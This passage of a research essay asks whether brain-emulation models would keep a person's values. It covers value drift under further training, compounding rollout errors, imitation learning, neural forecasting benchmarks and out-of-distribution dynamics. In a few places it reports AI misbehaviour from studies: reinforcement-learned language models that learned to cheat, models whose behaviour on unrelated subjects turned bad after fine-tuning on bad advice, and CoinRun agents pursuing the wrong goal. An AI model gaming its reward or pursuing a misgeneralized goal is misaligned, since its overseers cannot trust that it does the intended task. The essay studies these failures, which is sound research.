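Both solutions give the clinic what it asked for, but the second also removes the doctor's plainness. Reinforcement learning tends towards the solution closest to the original model because it only reweights what the model already does. The distance between old and new answers accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images, and 71% in the language models. Supervised training did even better than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues supplied the correct answers closest to the model's own.

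These studies measured abilities, though, and hardly examined values. The models that learned to cheat were also trained with reinforcement learning. Staying close to old behaviour does little to protect a model's values when every high-scoring answer involves cheating.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closer to the question of values, although its agents were very simple. Brown and Young trained small networks to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again with a second shape as the goal. Afterwards they put each agent into mazes with two objects, many of them pairs it had never had to choose between, and recorded which one it went to. By giving every object a single score, they could predict which object an agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs they had held back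 for testing.

After the second stage of training, an agent still had some preference for what it had learned to seek in the first, even if the two goals had nothing in common. When the goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and learned much less about the second goal's new features. Training on the same two goals in the opposite order could therefore produce an agent with different preferences.

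The reward always came with both the red colour and the cross shape, so the agents could have learned to value either one. In later choices, shape usually counted for more, which fits a known tendency of this type of network. The network's design therefore helped determine which feature the agents valued, and a brain model's design could affect its values in the same way.

The persistence of early values is mostly good for a brain model, but it might also keep the model from gaining new ones. If the doctor's old concerns already explain why a new experience was good, her model might never come to care about what was new in it, even though the doctor herself might have.

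### Models trained on human choices and brain activity

All of these models learned from text or from artificial rewards. Centaur is closer to a brain model because Marcel Binz and colleagues fitted it in 2025 to the choices people make in psychology experiments. Even predicting those choices perfectly would show only that Centaur was accurate at the start. To test whether it stays accurate, researchers would have to let its weights change as it and a group of people went through the same new experience.

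Some researchers have trained language models on brain activity. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, calls this brain-tuning. Her group takes a finished language model and trains it further so that its internal activity fits brain recordings of people listening to, for example, an audiobook. The tuned models can predict brain activity in new people and for new stories, so they have learned something general about how people process speech.

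Toneva also gives an example of how a good fit can mislead. Language models trained only on text could predict activity in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound, because longer written words usually have more sounds. When the researchers disrupted the models' information about word length, the models could no longer predict this activity. The researchers caught the problem because they already knew a good deal about the auditory cortex. Nobody understands the circuits behind guilt or loyalty nearly as well, so a model could predict activity there from something that merely tends to accompany guilt, and its developers might not find out until one occurred without the other.

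The most direct attempt to make a model's moral judgements more human by using brain data didn't succeed. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, used functional MRI scans of people who had read short stories about right and wrong actions and rated how wrong each one was. They fine-tuned several small language models on the scans, on a standard set of questions about everyday morality, or on both. Then they measured how well the models' internal activity predicted scans that they had held back. A score of 1 would be a perfect correlation:

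| Model | No fine-tuning | Moral questions and scans together |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.273 |

The scores for any one model varied with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so these differences aren't meaningful. Adding the scans didn't reliably improve the answers to the moral questions either, over 450 training runs. This is weak evidence against the general idea, because the models were small, the scans were few and coarse, and Karpov and colleagues call for more data. Even better answers wouldn't have shown that a model cares about what is wrong, because it can give the usual answer without caring, like the sociopaths Byrnes describes.

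### What carries over to a brain model

These experiments are evidence against the idea that a model will keep human values just because it learned from human data. Language models learned from an enormous amount of human data, yet training on a few thousand examples of bad advice changed how some of them behaved on unrelated subjects. Developers who trained a brain model on a reward with loopholes would be unwise to rely on it keeping human values any better.

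A brain model may be less likely to turn villainous in this way, at least if the persona theory is right. A language model has learned to write the words of cruel people. Recordings of the doctor would include her reading about cruel people, but presumably not much of her acting like one, so a model of her would have less of a cruel character for further training to strengthen. A model fitted to a hundred people would have to represent how their dispositions differ, and further training might move it from one person's dispositions towards another's. Each of its choices would still look human, so a test for inhuman behaviour would miss the change.

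The kind of further training probably matters more than whether the model is trained further at all. New recordings of the same doctor would train the model towards behaviour close to what it already produces, and training of that kind has tended to do the least damage. Training on a target that rewards hurried visits would push the model further from its current behaviour, and could teach it that it is the sort of doctor who hurries people.

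These results don't show how fast values drift. Many of the fine-tuning runs used only a few thousand examples or a few dozen steps, and the maze agents had at most two goals in total. Nobody has put a model through the equivalent of the 12 years over which the Dutch panel followed its participants, so it is still unknown whether small changes would accumulate or cancel out, as they largely seem to in people.

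## Do small errors grow when the model runs on its own output?

Even if the developers freeze the model's weights so that fine-tuning can't change its values, the model can still drift away from the person. In a closed-loop rollout, its predictions become its inputs, so an error at one step carries into the next.

Developers often measure accuracy with one-step prediction, which is easier than running the model on its own output. The model starts every prediction from the true recorded state, so its earlier mistakes don't affect later predictions. Slow brain signals also change little from one reading to the next, so a model can score fairly well by nearly repeating the last reading.

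In *NeuroWorld*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested one model on real brain activity and on its own output. They used functional MRI scans of four people who had each watched about 65 hours of video, including the sitcom *Friends*. When the model predicted one scan (1.49 seconds) ahead from the real history, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.54 with the real activity, where 1 would be perfect. When it started from a single real scan and ran on its own output for 20 steps, or half a minute, the correlation was 0.28.

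### How fast can errors grow?

Let e_t be the gap between the model's state and the true state after t steps, with both receiving the same sensory input. Two things contribute to the next gap. Even from the true state, the model would make some error, at most ε. It also starts from a slightly wrong state, and the step may stretch or shrink that discrepancy. If L is the largest factor by which a step can multiply it, then

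e_{t+1} ≤ L e_t + ε

Starting from e₀ = 0, the gap is at most ε after one step, Lε + ε after two and L²ε + Lε + ε after three. Adding up the series for T steps gives

e_T ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply εT if L is exactly 1. With ε = 0.001, the largest possible gap grows like this:

| Steps | L = 0.95 | L = 1 | L = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 0.018 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
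| 100 | 0.020 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 200 | 0.020 | 0.2 | 346 |

A one-step test could give all three models the same score. When L is 0.95, old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the gap never exceeds 0.02 however long the model runs. When L is 1.05, the limit on the gap passes 2.6 after 100 steps. If the activity only ranges from 0 to 1, a limit that large doesn't rule out any state. Making the model ten times more accurate would delay this growth by only about 47 steps.

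These are worst cases, and real errors partly cancel. If L is 1 and the errors are random and independent, the typical gap grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after a million steps it is about 1 instead of 1,000. Errors that always go in the same direction don't cancel, so over a long run a tiny consistent bias can produce a far larger gap than random errors of the same size, even though the two may score the same on a one-step test.

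A system is chaotic if nearby states move apart exponentially while the system stays within bounds. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast they separate. A small initial gap e₀ grows roughly as e₀ × e^(λt), and a positive λ is the usual sign of chaos. If every step multiplied gaps by exactly L, λ would be the natural log of L. With L at 1.05, λ is 0.049 per step and gaps double about every 14 steps. With L at 0.95, λ is −0.051 and gaps shrink. In a real system the stretching varies from state to state. The system can be stable overall even if some steps stretch errors, because λ is a long-run average, while L describes the worst case.

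In a chaotic system, even a model with the right rule diverges from the real system, because no recording captures the starting state perfectly. If the error is multiplied by 1.05 at each step, an error of one millionth reaches 1 after about 283 steps. The error stops growing once the model's state and the real state are as different as the system's states at two unrelated moments. How chaotic a working human brain is remains an open question, but if it is chaotic, a faithful model should be chaotic too.

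### When actions change the next input

So far the model and the person have received the same sensory input. Once the model acts, its mistakes also change what it sees and hears. Suppose the doctor's model gives a patient a slightly curt answer that the doctor would not have given. The model now has to respond to a patient who has become quiet and wary. Because the doctor is rarely curt, her recordings contain few examples of her regaining such a patient's trust.

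This loop can make errors grow even if the brain model and the outside world would each settle down on their own. Let e be the error in the model's brain state and d the difference between the model's surroundings and the ones the doctor would have been in. Suppose each keeps 90% of its own size from one step to the next and adds 20% of the other's:

e_{t+1} = 0.9e_t + 0.2d_t + 0.001

d_{t+1} = 0.9d_t + 0.2e_t

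Without the coupling, e would never exceed 0.01. With it, each error increases the other, both soon grow by about 10% a step, and e reaches 0.58 after 50 steps. A test that fed the model recorded sights and sounds would miss this growth, because it would hold d at zero.

Feedback from the world can also reduce errors. If the patient looks hurt and the model apologises, the visit returns to normal. But the model has to respond to the hurt look as the doctor would, and her recordings may not include that response.

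### What imitation learning adds

Robotics researchers have studied this problem for years, because the actions of a robot that copies a human driver change what it sees next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can compound, so that the upper limit on how much worse the learner performs than the expert it copies grows with the square of the task's length.

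Suppose a model picks the wrong action with probability ε in situations the expert visits, and the task lasts T steps. After its first mistake, the model may be in a situation the expert never visited, and it could get every remaining step wrong. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can lead to at most T wrong steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that limit is 10. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be 0.1.

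Some problems really do behave this badly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction problem in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

One way to derive this formula is to imagine a model that should leave a light as it was. A mistake flips the light, and every later step is wrong until another mistake flips it back. With the same ε and T, the formula gives 4.7 wrong steps, about 47 times as many as the error rate alone would give.

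Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The model first learns from an expert's demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action. The developers add these labeled situations to the data, retrain the model on all of it, and repeat the process, so the model learns to recover from its own errors. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

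With enough rounds, DAgger lowers the limit to roughly uTε. Here u is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in situations the model reaches. If a mistake takes three steps to repair, u is 3 and the limit falls from 10 to 0.3, assuming the error rate stays at 0.001. If nobody can repair the mistake, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears. For example, the doctor could repair the effect of a curt answer, but she couldn't take back a patient's secret once the model had revealed it.

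For a brain model, DAgger would mean putting the doctor into situations the model had created and recording her again. Developers could have an actor play the wary patient. But they couldn't set her neurons to the state the model was in, so they would learn how she responds to a wary patient she has just met, not how she would respond after an hour of the model's mistakes. They would also have to record her again whenever the model got into a new kind of trouble.

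Later work has made the quadratic limit look less inevitable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies models trained, as language models are, with the log loss, which penalises a model more the lower the probability it gave the expert's action. The analysis uses the chance p that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a demonstration, rather than counting mistakes at each step. Even if a departure ruins all T steps, the model's expected shortfall against the expert is at most pT. Under the paper's assumptions, p depends on the number of demonstrations but not on their length, so this limit grows in proportion to T instead of T². In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall, scaled for the length of the task, didn't increase as the task got longer.

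A brain model is unlikely to meet all of those assumptions. The main results require that the model can represent the expert's behaviour and that it uses the same weights at every step. A brain model does reuse its weights, but a frozen one can't fully represent a person who keeps learning. The most favourable result also requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. For experts who vary, as people do, Foster and colleagues proved that the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length when every step counts toward the score.

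A further problem is that brain states and muscle movements vary continuously. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that some tasks cause exponential error growth even when the surroundings and the expert are both stable. Their proof uses two worlds with different experts but demonstrations that look the same. The action that stabilises one world destabilises the other. A model that did nothing would be safe in both but wouldn't imitate either expert. If the model imitates well and its actions are a smooth, predictable function of the situation, it must destabilise one of the worlds, and small errors then grow exponentially. In a simulation of such a task, an ordinary imitator eventually did worse than random actions.

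The proof shows that such tasks exist, but not that caring for patients is one of them. Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid the problem. The model can commit to four or eight actions at a time, which keeps it from reacting to each of its own errors, or it can choose its actions in a more varied way. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also prevent exponential growth in errors. For a brain model, that would be a reason to record the doctor when she is tired, angry or recovering from a mistake, as well as on good days. But if the surroundings can be unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can always avoid exponential growth.

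### How well do forecasts of real brains hold up?

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can watch nearly all their neurons at once. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in one six-day-old fish for two hours while it saw moving patterns, flashes and other images. It then tested how well models could predict the next 32 readings, about half a minute, from either the last 4 readings or the last 256.

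Most models beat a baseline that repeated each neuron's recent average. A stronger baseline did not use the fish's current activity and instead predicted each neuron's usual response to whatever image was showing. When the models had only four past readings, fewer than half of the runs (53 of 120) beat this stronger baseline at the 32nd step. Longer histories improved predictions at the later steps. A model that used the microscope video directly did best with short histories, and its lead was largest when predicting one step ahead.

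The models in *ZAPBench* forecast later readings directly, without feeding their predictions back in, so the benchmark shows how quickly a brain becomes hard to predict but not how errors compound. Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *POCO*, included a model of the other kind, an autoregressive transformer, which builds a forecast one step at a time. They compared it with their own model, POCO, which produces all 16 steps at once. A score of 1 would be perfect, 0 is no better than copying the last reading, and a negative score is worse. These are the results for models trained on several recordings together:

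| Animal | Neurons per recording (approx.) | Forecast length | POCO | Autoregressive transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish | 11,000 | 15 s | 0.53 | −0.78 |
| Zebrafish | 77,000 | 8 s | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Mouse | 1,600 | 3 s | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| *C. elegans* | 126 | 6 s | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| *C. elegans* | 136 | 9 s | 0.21 | −0.68 |

For the zebrafish, the models predicted 512 summary signals instead of individual neurons. POCO's error rose gradually over the 16 steps, and even in the best case its squared error was about half that of the copying baseline.

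Compounding errors can't fully explain the transformer's poor scores. Duan and colleagues also tested a stripped-down version of POCO that predicted all 16 steps at once, without feeding its predictions back in, and it scored −0.97, −0.06 and 0.33 on the fish and mouse data, much like the transformer. The transformer also predicted data from simulated networks better than POCO did, so a model that predicts a simulated brain well may still fail on a real one.

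More recent results are more encouraging. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) presents a model that takes only the last four seconds of activity as input and runs on its own predictions. Its error grew more slowly than in proportion to time, and its activity neither died away nor exploded. The formula predicts this when L is below 1. But error also levels off once a model's predictions bear no relation to the real activity, because two unrelated states can only differ so much. Levelling off is therefore encouraging only if the error stays well below the typical difference between unrelated states.

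For people, the longest of these rollouts lasts two and a half minutes. Dong and colleagues extended theirs from 20 to 100 steps. They also checked how often the model's forecast of a 20-step stretch resembled the true recording closely enough to place it among the ten best matches:

| Length of run | Correlation with real activity | True recording in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps (30 s) | 0.276 | 85% |
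| 50 steps (75 s) | 0.247 | 67% |
| 100 steps (149 s) | 0.241 | 65% |

The correlation hardly falls after the 50th step because the model received the real video throughout, which kept pulling its activity back towards the viewer's. The flat correlation therefore doesn't show that the model is stable on its own. When the researchers gave it the wrong video, its correlation over 20 steps was only 0.11. A simple regression that predicted brain activity from the video alone scored 0.228, and by the end of the long run the model was doing only slightly better than that.

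*BrainVista* (2026), which also forecasts the brain activity of people watching videos, likewise feeds back predicted brain states but keeps the real stimulus. *Probabilistic Prediction of Neural Dynamics via Autoregressive Flow Matching* (2026) reports that past brain activity contributes most to accurate short forecasts. In a rollout, the model has to replace that activity with its own predictions. None of these tests lets the model's actions change the stimulus, so they measure errors in predicted brain activity while the stimulus stays as recorded.

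The models also predicted some regions much worse than others. In *NeuroWorld*, accuracy was highest in visual areas and lower in the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortex, which neuroscientists associate with judging how good an outcome is. Activity in those two regions may have depended less on the films. Still, a high average score could come mostly from predicting activity in visual areas, and so be little evidence that a model captures what people want.

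At one step every 1.49 seconds, the model would take about 21 million steps in a year, and more if it ran faster. Nobody can safely extrapolate from 100 steps to 21 million, particularly when a real video guided all 100.

### Training for long runs

Ordinary training, called teacher forcing, shows the model only true states, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own errors. An alternative is to let the model run freely during training and compare the whole run with the recording, but this goes wrong in a chaotic system because gradient descent has to calculate how a small early change affects the end of the run. If each step multiplies the effect by 1.05, it is 131 times larger after 100 steps. At 1.2 per step, it is about 83 million times larger, and the weight changes become useless.

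*Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023), by Hess and colleagues, introduced a compromise. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) describes it with this formula:

ẑ_t = (1 − α)z_t + αz̃_t

Here z_t is the model's own state and z̃_t is an estimate of the true state from the data. The model takes its next step from the mixture, ẑ_t. If α is 1, this is ordinary teacher forcing, and if α is 0, the model runs freely. (This α has nothing to do with the learning rate in the café example.)

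Even weak forcing can stop errors from growing during training. It multiplies the model's error by 1 − α before each step, so the growth factor falls from L to (1 − α)L. With L = 1.05 and α = 0.1, the factor is 0.945, and errors shrink. The same factor keeps the gradients from growing out of control. The model still partly produces most of the states it trains on, which makes training more like use. A related method, sparse teacher forcing, corrects the model only at intervals.

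The forcing stops when training ends, because a model running on its own has no recording to correct it. If the real system has an L of 1.05, a well-trained model will too, and its path will eventually separate from the true one. An accurate model has to reproduce this error growth, since a model that suppressed all of it would be more predictable than the real system.

Researchers therefore also compare a model's long-run statistics with those of the real system, including how often it visits different states and how strongly it fluctuates at different speeds. For example, forecasters can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year, so a climate simulation is good if its Novembers are about as wet and as changeable as real ones, even if it puts the rain on the wrong days.

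Average error can favour the worse model. Suppose a neuron's activity varies around a mean with variance σ². A model that always predicts the mean has an expected squared error of σ². A model that fluctuates realistically but with the wrong timing has an expected squared error of 2σ², because its own fluctuations add to the real ones. Its error is twice as large, although it behaves much more like the neuron. Lueckmann and colleagues accept that the average error in their benchmark is a weak test of whether predicted activity has realistic statistics, and they suggest adding tests of how activity fluctuates over time. They also note that brains are partly random, so even a perfect model would have some error, and nobody knows how much.

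### Which errors would change the model's values?

If the model's exact thoughts no longer match the doctor's after a week, that isn't evidence that its values have changed. Suppose someone made two perfect copies of the doctor on a Monday morning and gave them identical appointments. A few neurons would fire at slightly different times, one copy would pause before answering a question, and the patient would mention something new. By Friday the copies would have had different conversations and would remember different weeks, but both might still be patient with frightened people and bored by paperwork.

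A person's values show in the pattern of her choices over time. If a doctor breaks bad news plainly nine times out of ten, her model may do so at the same rate but with different patients and still be faithful to her. Its values have shifted if the rate falls to five in ten and stays there, and nothing the model experienced would have changed her in the same way. Researchers would have to look at many choices to detect this, since a single softened answer could come from either a faithful model or one that has shifted.

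If the model's weights are frozen, any lasting shift must be in its activity or its surroundings. Such a shift can still change what the model chooses. The rats in the salt experiment changed what they sought when their bodies signalled a lack of salt, and a model could similarly enter a state resembling exhaustion or fear and make the choices that go with it. People usually recover from such a state by sleeping, eating or waiting for it to pass. The model will recover only if it has learned how to, and recordings made during a few waking hours at a time may not show recovery.

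Stable states could prevent much of this drift. A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a small push, and a brain or model can likewise have states to which it tends to return. Let m be a disposition that is 1 when the model cares about its patients and −1 when it is indifferent to them, and suppose that at each step

m → m + 0.1(m − m³) + b

where b is a small, constant error. With b = 0, both 1 and −1 are stable, and the model corrects any disturbance that leaves m above zero. With b = −0.02, m slips to about 0.88 and stops. The model is slightly less caring than it should be, but it gets no worse.

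With b = −0.04, the stable state near 1 no longer exists. The change is slow at first, and m is still about 0.55 after 100 steps, so a developer who stopped testing there might conclude that the model was settling down. But m crosses zero at roughly step 170 and then settles near −1.16. Doubling a small error has turned a slight loss of warmth into complete indifference. Once m is near −1, the correcting force that used to maintain the model's concern for patients keeps it indifferent.

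A real disposition wouldn't follow such a simple equation, but the example shows why stability isn't enough. The model's stable states have to match the person's, and the model has to return to them after errors of the size it makes. Recordings of someone who stays near one stable state may reveal little about how far the person could be pushed from it and still return.

The Dutch panel suggests that people's values have a pull of this kind. If much of that pull comes from families, jobs and friends, a model running alone would lack that part even if it copied the brain extremely well.

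If the model keeps learning, it will correct some of its errors. Under the café rule, each visit multiplies any error in the expected value V by 1 − α. With α = 0.2, an error of 5 points falls to about 0.5 after ten visits. An error in the score doesn't shrink this way. If the model always scores 1 point too high, V settles 1 point too high. So for a model that learns this way, small errors in what it has already learned to like are less worrying than small errors in what it registers as good.

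Even self-correcting errors need new experience to correct them. Suppose a passing error makes the model predict terrible coffee at a café the woman loves. Another visit would begin to correct that prediction, but the prediction keeps the model from going. The doctor's model could likewise avoid a colleague it had come to distrust for no reason. People make this mistake too, though sometimes a friend gets them to go back to the café.

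## How well do these models predict a brain in conditions they never saw?

The woman's recordings at least included the café. Once a model is in use, it will also meet things that its recordings leave out, such as a new country or a serious illness. Researchers use the term distribution shift for any difference between the conditions a model learned from and those it meets in use. A model of the doctor could face several kinds:

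| What is new | Example | What the model must have captured |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | A type of image absent from her recordings | How her senses respond to the parts of the image |
| Individual | A second doctor, with only an hour of recordings | What the two brains share and where they differ |
| Task | Managing a budget instead of treating patients | How a goal changes what she notices and does |
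| Bodily state | Hunger, exhaustion or a dopamine drug | How her wants depend on her body |
| Direct intervention | An electrode that makes some neurons fire | What causes what inside her brain |

A model can predict a brain well in one kind of new condition and fail in another. Tests of two recent models, one of mouse vision and one of human brain scans, have mostly used new stimuli and new individuals.

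### From films to stripes and dots

Wang and colleagues, who modelled mouse visual cortex, recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. The mice watched films while a mount held their heads still above a treadmill.

The largest part of the model, called the core, turns video into visual features that many neurons could use. Smaller parts, fitted separately for each mouse, account for where the animal is looking, how alert it is and which features each neuron responds to. The researchers trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice and then froze it. For each new mouse they fitted only the smaller parts, using 4 to 76 minutes of its responses to films. They then tested the model on types of image that were not used in training, including still photographs, drifting stripes, flashing dots and noise patterns.

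Wang and colleagues divided the model's correlation with the recording by an estimate of the best correlation any model could reach, because even a perfect model can't match a noisy recording exactly. If the model scores 0.4 and a perfect one would score 0.6, the result is 0.67.

Given 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse watching film, the model scored above 0.55 on drifting stripes. A model trained from scratch on the same mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to do as well. The shared core also reproduced the preferences of single neurons. For the 11% of neurons predicted to be most sensitive to the angle of a stripe, the model's estimate of the preferred angle was typically within 4° of the measured one.

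The model succeeded with new stimuli, probably because films contain many edges and much movement, so a drifting stripe recombines features from the training films. The result for new mice is more modest, because the model still needed recordings from each of them. The mice also had no task to perform, which Wang and colleagues list among the model's limits.

### Predicting the scans of strangers

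The closest human counterpart is Meta's TRIBE v2, which d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues presented in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026). It predicts functional MRI activity across the brain from video, sound and text. Existing AI models first process the inputs, and another network learns to predict the scans from those models' internal activity. The team trained it on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people and tested it on 695 others.

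Without retraining, TRIBE v2 predicted the average response of a new group better than most members' own scans did. In the dataset with the clearest signal, its correlation with the group average was close to 0.4, about twice that of the typical member. But averaging removes individual differences along with the noise. A model of the doctor that predicted the average doctor would lose whatever is distinctive about her values. Up to an hour of further training on a person's own scans did improve predictions for that person.

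The team also ran classic experiments on the model. When shown pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words, it predicted activity in the regions that respond to each in real people. It also identified two regions that respond differently to sentences about emotional pain and sentences about physical pain. Of these tests, the pain test comes closest to the doctor's concern for her patients, but it covers only the response to hearing about pain.

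Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, tested TRIBE v2 with the patterns and tones that neuroscientists use to map the senses. The model handled movement well. Of the 1% of locations on the cortex that responded most to moving dots, 22% were in the brain's motion area, which covers only 0.42% of the cortex. But it had no visual-field map, in which different patches of cortex respond to different parts of the view, and no pitch map. Preferred pitches across its auditory cortex varied by about 0.14 octaves, compared with 2 octaves in an artificial model that Strawa had given a pitch map to check the method.

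TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the whole image before it predicts any brain activity, so it can't tell left from right. Nothing similar happens to its sound features, so the missing pitch map is harder to explain. The model seemed to have part of a visual map only when Strawa changed the geometry of the rings on the screen, and Strawa concludes that it was probably responding to overall properties of the image. Someone who tested only the altered rings could have counted this as a success.

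The model's scores were also two to three times lower in regions beneath the cortex, where much of the brain's reward circuitry lies. Scanners get a weaker signal from some of these regions, which may partly explain the lower scores. TRIBE v2 also treats the brain as a "passive observer" and doesn't model behaviour, which D'Ascoli and colleagues consider a more fundamental limitation.

### New tasks, bodily states and interventions

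People use the same chart differently depending on whether their task is to find the highest bar or to judge whether the chart is honest. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) compares TRIBE v2's predictions with an earlier study of people viewing data graphics. The model isn't designed to read questions printed in an image. Given only the pictures, it agreed with the human results mainly in perceptual regions.

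Newer designs try to include the task. *Flow Matching with In-Context Priors for Out-of-Distribution Brain Dynamics* (2026) describes a model that generates scans from a written account of an experiment, including the instructions and the participant's movements. This could help with a task that someone else sets. It would help less with predicting which tasks the doctor would choose, or how hard she would try at one she disliked. (If the new task were running a country, there would also be the separate question of how people themselves respond to power.)

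Changes in bodily state are more closely related to values. Once their bodies signalled a lack of salt, the rats in the salt experiment approached a lever they had always avoided. TRIBE v2 has no input for hunger or medication, so it predicts the same response to a picture of bread before and after lunch. The mouse model receives the animal's pupil size and running speed, which give some information about alertness but very little about appetite.

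A drug raises a further problem, which a small example can show. Suppose x is a patient's urge to gamble, and a daily dose u of a drug adds to it:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + g·u(t)

Here g is the patient's sensitivity to the drug. Before treatment the dose u is zero, so g has no effect on the recordings. If the patient then takes a dose of 1 every day, the urge approaches 10g. Two patients with identical recordings before treatment could therefore end up with urges of 1 and 5, if their values of g are 0.1 and 0.5. Natural changes in dopamine might give some indication of g, but only over the range they cover.

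*Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) makes this point with simulations and applies it to proposals to choose psychiatric treatments using a model of the patient. Two models may forecast brain activity without treatment equally well but predict different effects from the same treatment.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) says a complete wiring diagram wouldn't remove the problem, and recommends experiments that switch neurons on or off, for example with light. *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026) describes a test of this kind on cells from a macaque's retina. The researchers fitted detailed cell models using responses to single electrodes, then used the models to predict whether each cell would fire when several electrodes were active in new combinations. The same approach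 could test a model of reward circuits, if researchers could safely stimulate those circuits in enough ways.

### Two stable states, only one of them recorded

Even without a drug or an electrode, a brain may enter a state that the recordings never captured. Suppose the doctor's concern for her patients, m, follows the earlier rule, with stable states at 1 (caring) and −1 (indifferent):

m → m + 0.1(m − m³)

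Suppose m stayed between 0.6 and 1.4 throughout her recordings. A network could learn this rule perfectly over that range and follow another rule below it, such as adding 0.038 at each step whenever m is under 0.58. The two rules join smoothly, and no one could distinguish them using the recordings.

Then a terrible month pushes m to −0.2. The doctor falls to −1 and stays there, but the model returns to 1 within about 50 steps. The model is now kinder than she would be, so it has failed to keep her values. Another network with the same perfect fit might go to −3 and become worse than she would ever have been.

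Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*. They studied systems with two or more long-run patterns of behaviour, each reached from its own set of starting points, called a basin. If a flexible model has data from only some basins, then however much data it has, infinitely many versions of it can reproduce the behaviour in those basins perfectly and still be badly wrong about the rest.

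They confirmed this with a simple physical system that behaves like a ball settling into one of two hollows. They trained three common types of model 50 times each on paths into one hollow, and the models generally failed to predict what happened near the other. The same models could learn both hollows when the data included both. The failure occurs partly because recurrent networks with the usual starting weights tend to have a single stable state, and training on one hollow does not push them to develop a second.

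There is an exception if researchers already know the form of the rule. Suppose they know that the change in m at each step is

c₀ + c₁m + c₂m² + c₃m³

Four exact readings at different values of m then determine the four constants, from which the unrecorded state at −1 can be calculated. Göring and colleagues got the same result with a method that builds its rule from a list of possible terms. It predicted the unrecorded hollow when the list contained the right terms, and failed when the researchers removed the cubic term. Even with the right list, some paths are uninformative because they keep two terms in a fixed relation, as when rewards always arrive together. Nobody has such a list for the brain, and Göring and colleagues expect simple polynomials to be at best a convenient simplification there.

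They also took networks that already predicted both hollows and trained them further on data from only one. The error hardly changed for that hollow but rose about twentyfold for the other, which is another case of catastrophic forgetting. A model that had learned how the doctor behaves in despair could similarly forget it after a year of further training on her good days.

In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) report accurate predictions beyond tipping points without retraining, though they still call the problem "essentially unresolved". They train their models on many related systems that differ in some underlying setting. In many physical systems, such a setting affects only one or two terms of the equations, so they limit how much of the model the setting can change. They also let the model learn where its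 stable states are separately from how it moves around them.

The doctor's rule shows why this might work. We can represent lack of sleep by adding a constant b to m at every step. The caring state disappears once b falls below about −0.038. Suppose the recordings cover people with b between 0 and −0.02, all of whom still care. A model that has learned that b adds the same amount whatever the value of m can predict the value of b at which the caring state disappears. If the model instead lets b alter every term, small errors that hardly matter within the recorded range grow as b moves outside it.

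For a person, this would mean recording many people, or one person in many bodily states, and hoping that each state affects the brain in a simple way. Lack of sleep and dopamine drugs may well affect too many circuits for that to be true. Trede and colleagues note that a good biophysical model based only on healthy tissue should be able to predict which changes would cause epilepsy, and that data-driven models can't yet do this. Structural emulation has an advantage here, provided its rules for the neurons are right.

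### Competent play with the wrong goal

A model that stays competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal is harder to notice than one that breaks down. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in agents that learn from rewards.

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that scores points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin.

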